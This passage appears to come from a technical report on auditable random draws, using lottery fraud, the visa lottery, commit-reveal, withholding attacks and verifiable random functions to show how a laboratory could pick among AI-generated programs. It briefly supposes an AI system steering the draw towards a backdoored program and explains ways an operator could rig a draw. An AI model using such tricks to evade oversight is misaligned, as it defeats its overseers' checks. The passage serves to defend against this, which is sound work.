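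On those evenings, the file built two seeds from facts that Tipton could know in advance, such as the machine's name, how many numbers the game drew and their range. It then ran a fixed calculation on the seeds to get the winning numbers. Anyone who knew all the inputs and how the file combined them could do the same calculation weeks earlier. An investigator's consultant checked every Megabucks drawing since the machines arrived and found four between December 2007 and December 2010 that met the conditions. He recreated those conditions on the original machines and got the same numbers they had drawn.

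Tipton's friend Robert Rhodes told investigators that before the first of those drawings, on December 29, 2007, Tipton gave him index cards with several sets of numbers and said that one would win. Tipton may have needed more than one set because the lottery kept two machines in use at a time and the seed included the machine's name. Megabucks has almost 14 million possible combinations, but playing the few sets on the cards made a win nearly certain. Rhodes won a $2 million jackpot and took the cash option, which came to $783,257.72 after tax. He said Tipton gave him numbers again in 2010, but he lost his nerve and played only some of them, leaving out the winning set.

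Another game, Hot Lotto, also held a drawing in Iowa on December 29, 2010, with a jackpot of $16.5 million. Midpage's *State of Iowa v. Eddie Tipton* (2017), a summary of the state supreme court's decision, gives the sequence of events. A camera in a Des Moines shop had recorded a man buying the winning ticket six days before the drawing. Tipton could not legally collect a prize, and nobody came forward for months. In late 2011 investigators learned that one would-be claimant was a decoy. A trust claimed the prize exactly a year after the drawing but withdrew the claim the next month, and Iowa never paid. In October 2014 investigators released the shop's video and audio, and a tip from Maine identified the buyer as Tipton.

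At Tipton's trial in 2015, the state had no copy of the program. Iowa's old machines had been wiped, and prosecutors argued that he had used code that deleted itself. A jury convicted him on circumstantial evidence, including his access to the machines a month before the drawing. Wisconsin had kept its retired machines in locked storage, and the modified file was still on them when investigators collected them that September.

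By then, investigators suspected that they had not found all the rigged jackpots. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Jackpot fixing inquiry expands* (2015) quotes the retired Iowa official who had overseen the case: "If you find one cockroach, you have to assume there are 100 more." Once investigators had the program, they could work out which dates to check.

OCCRP's *US Man Faces 25 Years in Prison for Lottery Rigging* (2017) dates the first rigged jackpot to Colorado in 2005 and says the scheme reached five states: Colorado, Wisconsin, Iowa, Kansas and Oklahoma. Iowa's supreme court overturned Tipton's 2015 conviction in June 2017, largely because the state had taken too long to bring charges, but he had already agreed to plead guilty to ongoing criminal conduct. In August a judge sentenced him to up to 25 years in prison. The Journal's *Computer programmer gets 25 years for lottery scam* says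 he cheated four states out of $2.2 million. A prosecutor expected him to serve three to five years.

The unpredictability requirement failed here. Tipton only needed to know which number would win, not to make a particular one win. A committed seed would not have helped if he had chosen it or had access to it. A seed produced outside the association after ticket sales closed would have stopped him if the lottery had also published its rule for computing the winning numbers from the seed. Anyone could then have recomputed those numbers and seen that a machine running his file had announced the wrong ones.

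### What certification and statistical tests missed

The association sent its software to outside reviewers before a lottery used it, but the file on Wisconsin's machines was not the one it had submitted. Certification therefore showed that some version of the program was honest, but not that the machines were running it. Rhodes said Tipton claimed to have compiled the code on camera while an outside auditor watched online, and to have slipped in a file with the same size and checksum as the approved one. A checksum is a short number computed from a file, mainly to catch accidental damage. With the simpler kinds, a programmer can alter a file and then adjust it until the checksum matches. Doing this with a cryptographic hash is infeasible, so the lottery would have found the switch if it had hashed the installed file on a computer Tipton did not control and compared the result with a hash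 from the reviewers.

Statistical tests were unlikely to detect the rigging. Megabucks held about 300 drawings in the three years from the first rigged one to the last, and only four were affected. Those four sets of numbers could look ordinary, as the output of any good pseudorandom generator does. A laboratory that tested a machine on any day other than a trigger date, or before 8 p.m., would have tested only the unrigged part of the program. A better test would have been to set the clock to a trigger date, run the drawing twice and see whether the same numbers came up, but a tester would have had to suspect the dates first. A generator can also be predictable through a mathematical trapdoor that only its designer knows, and then there may be no trigger dates to find.

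Designers still offer uniformity tests as evidence for new lotteries. Ferreira, Zúquete and Bartolomeu (2026), in *Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems*, ran 10,000 trial lotteries with five entrants each and found that the wins were spread about as evenly as chance would predict. They also turned the seeds into an image and could not tell it by eye from the output of the Mersenne Twister, a common generator. But anyone who sees 624 consecutive outputs of the standard Mersenne Twister can calculate all the rest, so such tests are weak evidence of security. They are useful for catching honest mistakes of the kind that spoiled the 1969 draft. The case for Ferreira and colleagues' system depends on a separate argument they make about who could manipulate the draw.

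In both lottery frauds, investigators relied on evidence from ticket purchases and prize claims (sales records, a video and a suspicious trust) rather than on the numbers drawn. An AI system that steers a draw towards a program with a hidden flaw does not have to buy or claim anything, so an auditor would have to find the manipulation in the procedure itself.

Ball machines still have the advantage that people with no training can watch them. Pennsylvania continues to invite members of the public to its drawings, and a couple who served as witnesses told TribLive they were impressed by the checks behind the scenes. Watching doesn't reveal a little paint inside a ball, but it forces a cheat to tamper with physical objects at the site of the draw, usually with help. Perry needed several accomplices to rig one evening's drawing, whereas Tipton's file could be copied onto every new machine and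 go unnoticed for years. Rigged drawings also matter outside gambling because some selection procedures take their seed from published lottery results.

Tukey thought tables of random numbers were technically better than drawing from any bowl, but he still saw a place for a bowl in a public lottery. The 1970 draft drawing combined random number tables, which protected it against poor mixing, with cylinders that gave the public something to watch.

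## Fixing the candidates before the draw

The list of candidates has to be final before the outside seed is published, just as a lottery has to close ticket sales before its seed comes out. Otherwise, an operator can work out the winning position and put its favourite there, as it could if the seed came from the digits of pi, which are known in advance. An auditor who reruns the draw will find nothing wrong.

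NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* gives a general procedure for this. The operator first publishes a statement S, which sets out exactly how the draw will work and which future random value, R, it will use. Once R is published, anyone can compute the seed as Hash(S || R), where || means joining the two end to end. R can come from a beacon, a service that publishes fresh, signed random values on a schedule, such as one a minute.

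### From a list to a winner

For the running example of 1,000 candidate programs, the procedure has seven steps:

1. The operator hashes each candidate, joins a random 32-byte string called a salt to the result, and hashes the two together.
2. It sorts the 1,000 salted hashes in numerical order and numbers them from 0 to 999.
3. It signs the list, along with the rule for the draw, and publishes both.
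4. Somebody independent of the operator records when the list arrived.
5. At a later time named in the rule, an outside source publishes R.
6. Anyone can now compute the seed, Hash(L || R), where L is the hash of everything the operator signed.
7. The rule turns the seed into a number from 0 to 999, and the operator reveals that candidate and its salt.

The salts keep the candidates private. Without them, anyone who could guess the text of a program could hash the guess and look for the result in the list. Salts also hide duplicates, because two copies of the same program get different hashes.

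Sorting the list settles which candidate has which number. The signature proves who made the list but not when, since the operator could build a list after R was public and write an earlier date on it. The independent record in step 4 rules that out.

Including L in the seed means that two lists drawn with the same R do not automatically share a winning position. The operator still needs to fix the list before R is known, because otherwise it can use R to edit the list by trial and error until its favourite wins.

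A list of 1,000 hashes takes up 32,000 bytes, so the operator can publish all of it. For a much longer list, it can publish a Merkle root instead. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single 32-byte hash, the root, remains. With 1,000 entries this takes ten rounds. Changing any entry would change the root. To prove later that the winner was, say, number 417, the operator reveals that entry and the ten other hashes needed to compute the root from it, one for each round, and the auditor recomputes the root. The operator must publish the number of entries with the root, because otherwise it could claim a different length after seeing R, which would change the winner.

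Step 7 should not simply take a remainder, which in the earlier example gave 24 of the 1,000 candidates twice the chance of the others. With a short random number, the bias can affect much more of the list. Suppose the rule picks from 200 candidates by reading one byte of the generator's output, a number from 0 to 255, and taking the remainder after division by 200. The first 56 candidates each have two byte values that select them, and the other 144 each have one. The first 56 make up 28% of the list, but one of them wins almost 44% of the time.

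Rejection sampling removes this bias. The procedure discards any byte from 200 to 255 and reads the next one, so each candidate has one winning byte. A draw takes 1.28 bytes on average. The replacement bytes must come from the same seed in a fixed order, because an operator who could request a new seed after a rejected byte would get another chance at a preferred result. For 1,000 candidates, the procedure can read ten bits at a time and discard any number from 1,000 to 1,023. Using a 64-bit number would make the bias negligible even without rejection, but rejection takes almost no extra work.

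### The visa lottery that ran twice

The United States offers 50,000 diversity visas a year to people from countries that have sent it relatively few immigrants, and the law requires officials to issue them in random order. In *Smirnov v. Clinton* (2012), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, described how the draw for 2012 went wrong. Almost 15 million petitions arrived in 30 days. A computer was supposed to number them roughly in order of arrival, shuffle the numbers within each region of the world, and take the winners from the top of each shuffled list.

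Officials posted the results on May 1, 2011, and people soon complained that nearly all the winners had applied on the first two days. The new randomizing program had taken petitions in their physical order on the hard drives rather than at random, so 98% of the winners came from those two days. The other 2% won only because the storage software had put some later petitions into gaps among the early ones.

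The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011) found that managers had asked a contractor to write a new program to replace a commercial statistics program that had worked for years. The contractor's tests checked that each region had the right limit and that the total number of winners was correct, but an unshuffled list would pass both tests.

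The State Department's *Important Notice regarding the 2012 Diversity Visa Program* (2011) voided the lottery's results and announced a new draw from the original entries. About 22,000 people had already seen that they had won, and some sued to keep their places. The D.C. Circuit ruled against them because the first lottery had broken the department's own rule that entries be ranked at random. Most of the 22,000 did not win the second draw.

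The department had a good reason to draw again, but an outsider cannot tell an honest redraw from grinding. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, use the visa lottery to show how an agency could prove that it had followed its announced rules. They note that the software apparently took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so another run would produce different winners. Nobody outside the department could have confirmed that the second draw was random, or that officials had not run it several times.

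The department would not have needed a second draw if it had fixed the entries and the rule, then used a recorded seed from an outside source. A corrected program could have used the same seed to produce the only valid set of winners. For this to work, the public rule has to describe the shuffle separately from the program, because a commitment to faulty code proves only that the agency ran that code.

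Publishing all the entries would have made checking easy, but applicants do not want to reveal that they applied. Some winners risk reprisals from people who suspect they won by secretly helping the US government. Replacing names with record numbers would not be enough, because officials could wait for the draw and then assign the winning numbers to people they favoured.

Kroll and colleagues propose that the department publish a commitment to its source code long before the draw, for example in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It would also publish a commitment to the applicants' data. The seed would combine a value that the department published before applications opened, a value from a public ceremony or outside organizations, and a hash of each application. Officials could not steer the draw by rearranging applications, because the department would not control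 the second value.

The department would then publish a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. This proof would show that the committed program, run on the committed entries, gives the announced winners. A laboratory could use the same method if it did not want to publish the 999 programs that lost. The proposal is a sketch and omits the full technical analysis. The proof would also not show whether the code shuffles properly, so Kroll and colleagues want an oversight body to review the code as well.

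### Registering only one list

An operator can follow the required order of events and still grind. Before R is published, it can prepare 1,000 versions of its list that differ only in their salts and have an independent party record each one. Each version gives a different seed, so once R is published the operator can choose among 1,000 results. It then shows the auditor only the version it prefers, whose signature and timestamp are both genuine.

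In *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) address this problem with NoCherry, a protocol they developed at the company Forest AI. They use it mainly to check private AI benchmarks, which are sets of test questions that the owner keeps secret so that models can't train on them. This secrecy also keeps outsiders from telling whether the questions are any good. The owner can reveal a sample, but if it picks the sample itself, it can leave out the flawed questions.

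NoCherry involves four parties. The committer owns the data and publishes a signed list of salted hashes. Several servers, each with a different operator, record when the list arrived. A beacon, drand's quicknet, supplies the random value. A group of organizations runs quicknet jointly, and it produces a new value every three seconds. A verifier checks the result.

Each value belongs to a numbered round. The committer writes the current round's number, called the anchor, into the list before signing it, and every server must use the value from two rounds later. If the anchor is round 500, the sample comes from round 502. A server refuses any list that arrives less than a second before that round is due, and it may not switch to a later round. The committer therefore has between two and five seconds to get the list to every server, depending on when in round 500 it signs.

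The anchor matters because the servers don't communicate with each other. If each used the next round after it received the list, one server could receive the list just before a new round and another just after, and they could draw different samples. Karamuk and colleagues tested this with three servers. When the arrivals were spread over 1.5 seconds, the servers split between two rounds in half of the trials. Across all the spreads they tried, 208 of the 211 splits produced different samples, and a dishonest owner could have picked the better one.

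Once the beacon value is published, every server computes the same sample and signs a receipt containing the list, its arrival time, the beacon value and the selected items. The committer then reveals those items and their salts. A verifier can check all of this offline, even years after the servers have shut down. If the committer doesn't reveal a selected item, the audit fails.

Each audit has a name, consisting of the committer's public key, a series title and a number within that series, to prevent the committer from registering many lists. An honest server accepts only one list under each name. The verifier fixes the name and the required servers in advance, and demands a receipt for the same list from each server. One honest server then limits the committer to one usable list, even if all the other servers collude with the committer.

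Extra lists can considerably increase the chance that an audit misses every bad question. Suppose 10 of 1,000 test questions are bad and the audit samples 10% of the set. The sample misses all ten with a probability of 0.35. If the owner can secretly register five lists and show only the best result, that probability rises to 0.88. With 50 bad questions, five lists raise it only from 0.0045 to 0.022, so random audits still work well against widespread problems.

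Extra attempts also weaken the threat of punishment. With one bad question and a 10% sample, an owner that cares only about its average payoff has no reason to cheat if the penalty is at least nine times the gain. With five hidden attempts, the penalty would have to be 99,999 times the gain, because the owner would be caught only if all five samples included the question.

A committer could also register one list, see that the sample looks bad and abandon the list, claiming that a server had failed to respond. To guard against this, the verifier asks every required server what it recorded under the name. If any of them holds a list that the committer signed, the committer must complete the audit with that list or fail. The committer may start again under a new name only if every server answers and none has a record of the old name. The drawback is that a real breakdown at one server can make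 an honest committer fail.

Karamuk and colleagues tested the anchor rule in 630 trials with the live beacon and three servers. They deliberately delayed 420 of the trials. As a result, many lists arrived too late, and the servers accepted 807 of 1,890 submissions. Every accepted list used the correct round, and the servers never disagreed.

Getting all the receipts was harder. When the committer took its anchor from the latest round that a public relay reported, only 39 of 70 undelayed trials succeeded at all three servers, because the relay often lagged. Checking the round against the committer's own clock raised this to 126 of 140. All the remaining failures occurred when the researchers spread the submissions over 2.5 or 3 seconds. A laboratory choosing a program can easily wait an hour for its random value, and doing so would avoid most of these failures.

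The test shows that the software follows the anchor rule under these conditions. It did not cover real network delays, clocks that drift apart or dishonest servers, and it used an older version of the message format. The security arguments are sketches rather than full proofs, and they assume that at least one required server reports arrival times honestly. Karamuk and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is close to the property they want to establish. If all the required servers collude with the committer, they can accept a list after the value is public and backdate it.

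The name rule gives no protection if a verifier accepts any key, because anyone can generate a new one for free. The planned first use, a video benchmark, would admit one invited participant per institution.

A laboratory could adopt the same one-draw rule for its 1,000 programs. Before generating them, it would publish a single name for the draw, the required servers and the time of the random value. Only the list registered under that name would count, and the laboratory could not replace it if it disliked the winner. Unlike an unfinished benchmark audit, which counts against the benchmark's owner, an unfinished selection may suit an operator that would rather have no program than the winner. The rule therefore needs a fallback for a failed draw, which should be something the operator would not prefer, such as continuing with the old program.

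### What can still be wrong with the list

None of these steps establishes that the list is complete. The operator can leave out candidates that passed the check, and no hash will show that they are missing. It can also add entries that should not be there. Kroll and colleagues warn that visa officials could insert "shills", entries with no real applicant behind them, and if a shill won, give its place to anyone they liked. They consider it difficult to prove that a list has no shills, though they point to methods from voting systems. Karamuk and colleagues likewise leave it to a separate process to establish that the committed items are the right ones.

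With AI outputs, fake entries are especially dangerous if the rule allows replacements. NIST notes that a procedure may have to provide for a selected item that turns out to be unavailable. If it does so in the obvious way, by taking the next item that the seed selects, an operator could fill 999 of the 1,000 places with hashes that match no output and put its favourite in the last. Whenever the seed selected a fake entry, the operator would report that it couldn't open it, and the draw would continue until it reached the favourite. The favourite would win every time, even though the draw was perfectly random. The draw should therefore end as a failure if the operator can't open a selected entry.

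An auditor can catch this trick by also inspecting some losing candidates. The seed that picks the winner can also pick 100 other entries for the operator to open. If 999 places are empty, the auditor will find out immediately. If ten are empty, the sample will include at least one about 65% of the time, as in the benchmark example.

Near-copies are harder to deal with. If 50 of the candidates share a hidden flaw, a sample of 100 will almost certainly include at least one of them. But that helps only if the reviewer recognizes the flaw, and all 50 have already passed a check meant to find flaws. A laboratory could reduce this risk by having someone other than the operator decide how to generate the candidates and when to stop.

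The procedure also assumes that nobody knew R before the list was final. An operator that colluded with the people running the beacon could learn R early and arrange its list accordingly. NIST considers a different danger, that the beacon's staff could choose R to produce a particular winner. It suggests that the operator also commit to a secret value in its statement and mix that value into the seed, so that the staff can't work out which R would produce which winner. But once R is published, only the operator can compute the result, and it can do so before deciding whether to reveal its secret.

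## Commit-reveal and the party that reveals last

Commit-reveal lets people who distrust each other produce a random number without any outside source. Each participant commits to a secret value, then they all reveal their values and combine them. The main weakness is that the last participant to reveal can see the winner before deciding whether to reveal its value, as an operator with a secret can.

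### Flipping a coin by telephone

*Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) describes the two-person case. Alice and Bob have divorced, live in different cities and want to flip a coin for the car, but neither trusts the other to flip it and report the result. So Alice picks a number and sends Bob a scrambled version of it. Bob guesses whether the number is even or odd, and then Alice reveals the number. If Bob guessed correctly, the result is heads.

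The scrambled version must hide the answer from Bob and prevent Alice from changing it. Blum achieves both with arithmetic on remainders. Bob multiplies two large secret primes of a suitable type and sends Alice the product, n. Alice picks a number x and sends back the remainder when x² is divided by n. Four numbers below n give that remainder, and a quick calculation sorts them into two pairs. Bob guesses which pair contains x, instead of guessing whether x is even or odd.

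If n is 21 (3 × 7) and Alice picks 2, she sends 4. The numbers 5, 16 and 19 also give 4 (5² is 25, which leaves 4 when divided by 21), and the four numbers form two pairs, 2 with 19 and 5 with 16. Bob can't tell which pair Alice's number came from, even though he knows the factors of n. Alice could cheat only by finding a number in the other pair, which would give her the factors, since 5 − 2 is 3, which divides 21. Blum assumed factoring n was infeasible with 80-digit primes. A hash commitment now serves the same purpose more simply.

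Alice learns the result before Bob does. Blum saw that if she didn't like it, she could stop there and claim that Bob never sent his guess. Blum proposed a judge who would collect the signed messages and force the parties to finish.

### Adding more participants

Choi (2025), in *Distributed Randomness in Adversarial Settings*, gives the version for any number of participants. To draw one of the 1,000 candidates, they would proceed as follows:

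1. Each participant picks a random number from 0 to 999 and publishes a commitment to it.
2. Once all the commitments are public, each participant reveals its number, and the others check it against the commitment.
3. They add the numbers and take the remainder after division by 1,000.

Without the commitments, whoever sent the last number would control the draw. If the first two participants sent 614 and 729, a third who wanted candidate 12 would only have to send 669.

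If everyone reveals, one honest participant is enough to make the result uniform. Let s be the remainder when the sum of the other participants' numbers is divided by 1,000. They had to fix those numbers while the honest one was still hidden, so s cannot depend on it. For any s, exactly one honest number leads to each candidate, and the honest participant was equally likely to pick any of the 1,000 numbers.

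This argument can fail if a participant copies someone else's commitment. Many systems combine values by XOR, which compares them bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever the number of 1s is odd. A cheat could copy an honest participant's commitment, wait for that participant to reveal their value, and then reveal the same value so that the two cancel out. Ferreira and colleagues' blockchain lottery prevents this by hashing each participant's address along with their secret.

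Keybase (2019) built a commit-reveal coin flip into its messaging app. Everyone online contributes a 32-byte secret, and a user who trusts any one participant can trust the result. But the device that starts the flip decides whose commitments arrived in time, so it could leave out the only honest participant.

### Refusing to reveal

Suppose a laboratory and an auditor run the draw. The laboratory commits to 614 and the auditor to 729. The auditor reveals first, so the laboratory can add the numbers and see that candidate 343 will win. If it prefers another candidate, it can report a disk failure and never open its commitment. Refusing to reveal after seeing the result is called withholding.

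If the two then draw again, the laboratory has gained a second try. With two tries, the grinding formula gives 1 − (1 − p)², so a 50% chance rises to 75%. As Keybase says, a participant who vanishes can prevent a flip from finishing but can't change that flip's outcome. Vanishing can still change the final result if the group flips again. Keybase's app shows who vanished, which makes the trick hard to repeat.

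The rule could instead drop the missing number and carry on, but the laboratory would then know both possible winners, 343 and 729, before deciding whether to reveal. If the numbers are simply added, a laboratory that wants an even-numbered candidate can commit to any odd number. Exactly one of the two results will then be even, so the laboratory gets its way every time instead of 75% of the time. Hashing the revealed values together to make the seed removes this guarantee, because the two results are then unrelated.

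Colluders gain much more than a single party acting alone. If k of them reveal last and the rule drops missing values, each can reveal or withhold, which gives them up to 2^k results to choose from. With hashing, ten colluders have 1,024 results and a 64% chance of getting their favourite selected from 1,000 candidates. With plain addition, they can guarantee it by committing to 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, because they can then add any number from 0 to 1,023 to the honest total by choosing which values to reveal.

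### Why extra rounds leave some bias

A natural response is to release the result gradually over many messages, so that nobody learns it much earlier than the others. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that this can reduce the bias but never remove it. The theorem covers two parties who exchange messages for r rounds, with no outside help, and then each output a bit. An honest party must output a bit even if the other stops. If their bits agree with probability at least 1/2 + ε when both are honest, one party can cheat so that the other's bit is 1 with probability at least ε/(4r + 1) away from one half.

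If the parties always agree, ε is 1/2. A cheating party can then raise the probability of some result from 50% to at least 60% in a one-round protocol, or to at least 51.2% in a ten-round protocol.

The proof uses the backup bit that each party would output if the other quit at a given point. Before any messages, the two backup bits are independent, so if they are fair they match half the time. If one is unfair, the other party can exploit that by quitting immediately. By the end they must match with probability at least 1/2 + ε, so at some point a message must make a match more likely. A cheating party that wants a 0 follows the protocol up to that message and checks its own backup bit. If the bit is 0, it sends the message and then quits, which makes the other party more likely to output 0. If the bit is 1, it quits without sending the message. Cleve defines 4r + 1 such ways of quitting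 and shows that their average bias is at least ε/(4r + 1), so at least one of them has a bias that large.

Stronger encryption does not help, because the cheat breaks no codes and only has to stop early.

Cleve also describes a protocol that keeps the bias small. The parties flip r coins, one per round, and output the majority result. If the party revealing the coins quits, the other party picks the missing coins at random. Quitting therefore changes only the coin the cheat has just seen. With 101 coins, that coin decides the majority only if the other 100 split evenly, which happens about 8% of the time. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√r, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

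The limit also applies to larger groups in which half the members cheat, since each half can be treated as one of the two parties. If fewer than half cheat, earlier protocols that Cleve cites make the bias negligible.

### What the remedies cost

Practical remedies change one of the theorem's assumptions. The simplest is to make participants pay a deposit they lose if they don't reveal. An early version of RANDAO, which the Ethereum blockchain now uses in a different form, worked this way.

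The deposit needed to deter withholding depends on what a cheat stands to gain. Suppose a cheat would gain $100,000 from an outcome with a 50% chance. If withholding leads to a fresh draw that nobody can foresee, the cheat gains $50,000 on average by withholding, so any larger deposit deters it. But if the rule drops the missing value, the cheat can check in advance that withholding will produce the outcome, so the deposit must exceed $100,000.

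Choi points out that a deposit scheme must also punish honest participants whose connections fail, because nobody can tell failure from withholding. An attacker might block a rival's message to make the rival lose its deposit. Whoever sets the deposit also has to know what manipulation is worth, which is reasonable for a lottery but not for a draw with unknown uses. A hidden backdoor in an AI laboratory's software would be very hard to price, and an AI system that wanted one might not care about the laboratory's money.

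Secret sharing lets the other participants recover a value that one participant withholds. In Shamir's scheme, a participant picks a random polynomial of degree t whose value at zero is the secret, and gives each member of the group the polynomial's value at a different nonzero point. Any t + 1 of these shares determine the polynomial and therefore the secret, but t shares give no information about it. With t = 1, for example, the polynomial is a straight line, and it takes two points to determine a line.

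In a group of nine with t = 4, any five members can recover a missing value, so four dishonest members can neither block the draw nor read the honest members' secrets early. Five can read them, and if they do so before committing to their own values, they can choose the winner. The method therefore requires an honest majority instead of one honest participant. Choi cites the 2022 theft of $625 million from the Ronin network as a case where the assumption of an honest majority failed. Members also have to prove that the shares they hand out are correct, and the number of shares grows with the square of the group's size. Some public beacons use threshold signatures, which apply the same idea to signing.

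The rule could instead replace a missing number with a default, such as zero or, as Ferreira and colleagues do, the participant's published commitment. A missing number then can't stop the draw, but the last participant to reveal knows both its own number and the default, so it can still choose between two results. To prevent this, Ferreira and colleagues add the hash of a later block on the blockchain, which nobody knows when the participants decide whether to reveal. This removes the last participant's advantage but gives some power to whoever assembles the blocks, who could leave out another participant's reveal or try to influence the final hash. The lottery's creator also has to trigger the final calculation within 255 blocks, so the rules need to cover the case where the creator sees the winner and does nothing.

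A related remedy makes the final calculation so slow that nobody can finish it before the deadline for revealing.

*Commit-Reveal²* (Lee and Gee, 2025) randomizes the order in which participants reveal their secrets, so that nobody can arrange to be last. Each participant hashes its secret to get an inner value, hashes the inner value to get an outer value, and publishes the outer value. Everyone then reveals their inner values, which still hide the secrets. Combining a hash of all the inner values with each participant's outer value gives that participant a number, and participants reveal their secrets from the highest number to the lowest. The final result is a hash of all the secrets.

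A lone cheat among ten participants is then last only 10% of the time. If withholding would raise its chance of getting the result it wants from 50% to 75% when it is last, its overall chance is 52.5%. But someone must also be the last to reveal an inner value, and that participant can work out the order and drop out if it is unfavourable. If the group starts again, the cheat gets another chance to be last, so the scheme still needs deposits. Lee and Gee left a security proof and an economic analysis to later work.

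Their cheaper version moves most of the messages off the blockchain. This cuts the computing charge for ten participants from about 2.5 million units to 176,000, and a draw with three participants would have cost about $4.46 at late-2024 prices. However, a leader collects all the secrets before submitting them, so the leader sees the result first and needs a strong reason not to withhold it.

### Letting the auditor go last

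The laboratory and the auditor can't use secret sharing, because with only two parties the auditor could open the laboratory's value immediately. A random order would still put the laboratory last half the time. It is better to fix the order so that the auditor always reveals last. The auditor commits to 729, the laboratory announces 614, and then the auditor opens its commitment. The laboratory therefore can't withhold its value after seeing the winner.

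The auditor now has that power, so it should have no stake in which candidate wins. It must also keep its number secret until the laboratory has announced its own, since a laboratory that knew the number was 729 could pick any winner. Using several auditors from different organizations would make a leak less dangerous, because the laboratory could not choose the winner if even one of them kept its number secret. However, any one of them could then delay the draw.

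If the laboratory has to reveal last, the rule can forbid a second draw and fall back on the old program when the laboratory withholds its value. Withholding then cannot raise the favourite's chance above 0.1%. But a laboratory that ran many draws and completed only those its favourites won would have only bad winners, each with a valid proof. The auditor therefore needs to count the unfinished draws as well as check the finished ones.

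### A checkpoint that travellers can check afterwards

Some draws need to stay secret for a while. Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* quotes Ed Felten's design for one such draw. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air travellers, wants to search a random few without letting anyone predict who they will be, and travellers want to know that officials didn't single them out.

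Each morning, the TSA commits to a secret random number R. Officials then roll dice in public to get a second number, Q, and add it to R to get the day's key, K. When a traveller arrives, a fixed function of K and the traveller's name decides whether to search them. In the evening the TSA opens its commitment to R, and any traveller can add Q to R and recompute the decision.

R keeps the key secret during the day, and the dice keep the TSA from choosing it. The TSA has to commit to R before the dice are rolled, because officials who saw the dice first could pick an R that gave whatever key they wanted. The function also has to be public in advance and use the key properly. One reader imagined a function that ignored the key and selected people for search if their surnames were on a list.

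The TSA gains much less from withholding than the laboratory does. By evening the searches have happened, so refusing to open R cannot change the result. It can only hide that officials ignored the rule, and travellers can treat a refusal as evidence that they did. The design does not stop an official who knows the key from warning a friend.

A laboratory could use the same method to choose which AI requests to send for human review, the task that the models in Ezaki and colleagues' tests did badly. Senders could not tailor their requests to avoid review, and an auditor could check each day's choices that evening. R must stay secret until then, because revealing it early would let anyone who had not yet sent a request or reached the checkpoint work out their own result.

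## Verifiable random functions and the key holder

Travellers at Felten's checkpoint have to wait until evening for proof, because the number needed to verify one decision would also reveal all the others. A verifiable random function (VRF) removes the wait. Its outputs look random, and the holder of its secret key can prove that any one output is correct without revealing the key.

*Verifiable Random Functions* (Micali, Rabin and Vadhan, 1999) introduced the idea to fix a weakness in pseudorandom functions, which use a secret key to turn any input into a random-looking output. Only someone with the key can check an output, so the key holder can announce a false one. Publishing the key would let anyone check that output, but it would also let them compute every other output.

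### What a VRF guarantees

A VRF consists of three procedures. Key generation produces a secret key and a matching public key. Evaluation takes the secret key and an input, and produces an output and a proof. Verification takes the public key, the input, the output and the proof, and accepts or rejects them.

Uniqueness means that for any public key and input, nobody can get two different outputs accepted. Micali and colleagues require this even if the key holder made the public key improperly.

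Pseudorandomness means that people without the secret key can't tell a new output from a random value. In the formal test, a tester gets outputs and proofs for any inputs it chooses, then picks an input it has not tried. It receives either the true output or a random value, with equal probability, and has to guess which. No feasible tester can be right noticeably more than half the time.

Most ordinary digital signature schemes can't replace a verifiable random function because they allow many valid signatures on one message. A signer could make thousands of them and keep the one whose hash selects its favourite candidate. Telling the signer to use a method that gives only one signature doesn't help, because nobody can check whether it did, so the verification procedure has to accept only one signature for each message.

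### The elliptic-curve construction

*RFC 9381*, an Internet Research Task Force specification by Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues, describes a VRF based on elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get another. Adding x copies of a point B together gives the point xB. This is quick to compute, but on a well-chosen curve nobody knows a feasible way to recover x from B and xB. The specification fixes B, the secret key is a number x, and the public key is the point Y = xB.

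To evaluate the function, the key holder takes four steps:

1. It hashes the input to a point H on the curve.
2. It multiplies H by the secret key to get Γ = xH.
3. It proves that the x linking H to Γ is the same x that links B to Y.
4. It hashes Γ to get the output.

To make the proof, the key holder picks a one-time secret number k and computes kB and kH. It hashes Y, H, Γ, kB and kH to get a number c. Then it computes s = k + cx, keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed prime q. The proof consists of Γ, c and s. The verifier computes sB − cY and sH − cΓ, which equal kB and kH if the key holder was honest, and checks that hashing them with Y, H and Γ gives c again.

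Small numbers show how the arithmetic works. Suppose the "points" are ordinary numbers, all results are remainders after division by 101, B is 2 and x is 7, so Y is 14. If the input hashes to H = 30, Γ is 210, which leaves 8. With k = 5, kB is 10 and kH is 150, which leaves 49. If the hash gives c = 3, s is 5 + 3 × 7 = 26. The verifier gets 26 × 2 − 3 × 14 = 10 and 26 × 30 − 3 × 8 = 756, which leaves 49, so both values match. (This toy version is not secure, because anyone can find x by dividing 14 by 2.)

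To pass off a false Γ, a cheat must choose the two points that replace kB and kH without knowing c, because c is a hash of them. For any pair of points, at most one value of c would make both checks work. Since c has 128 bits, each attempt succeeds with a probability of about 1 in 2^128. The key holder can make many valid proofs by changing k, but they all lead to the same output, because step 4 doesn't use k.

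Uniqueness still requires the verifier to take the curve and B from the specification, not from the key holder. Goldberg and colleagues also specify a VRF based on RSA, an older public-key system. It guarantees uniqueness only for properly generated keys, and they forbid its use where the key holder might cheat when generating the key. NCC Group's *Rigging the Vote* (2023) reports an implementation oversight that broke uniqueness, which could let a cheater rig the voting committees that some blockchains choose with VRFs.

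### What the key holder can still do

Once an operator has registered a public key and the rules have fixed the input, the operator can produce only one valid seed. It can no longer try different seeds until one gives the result it wants, so a dishonest operator would look for another choice to exploit.

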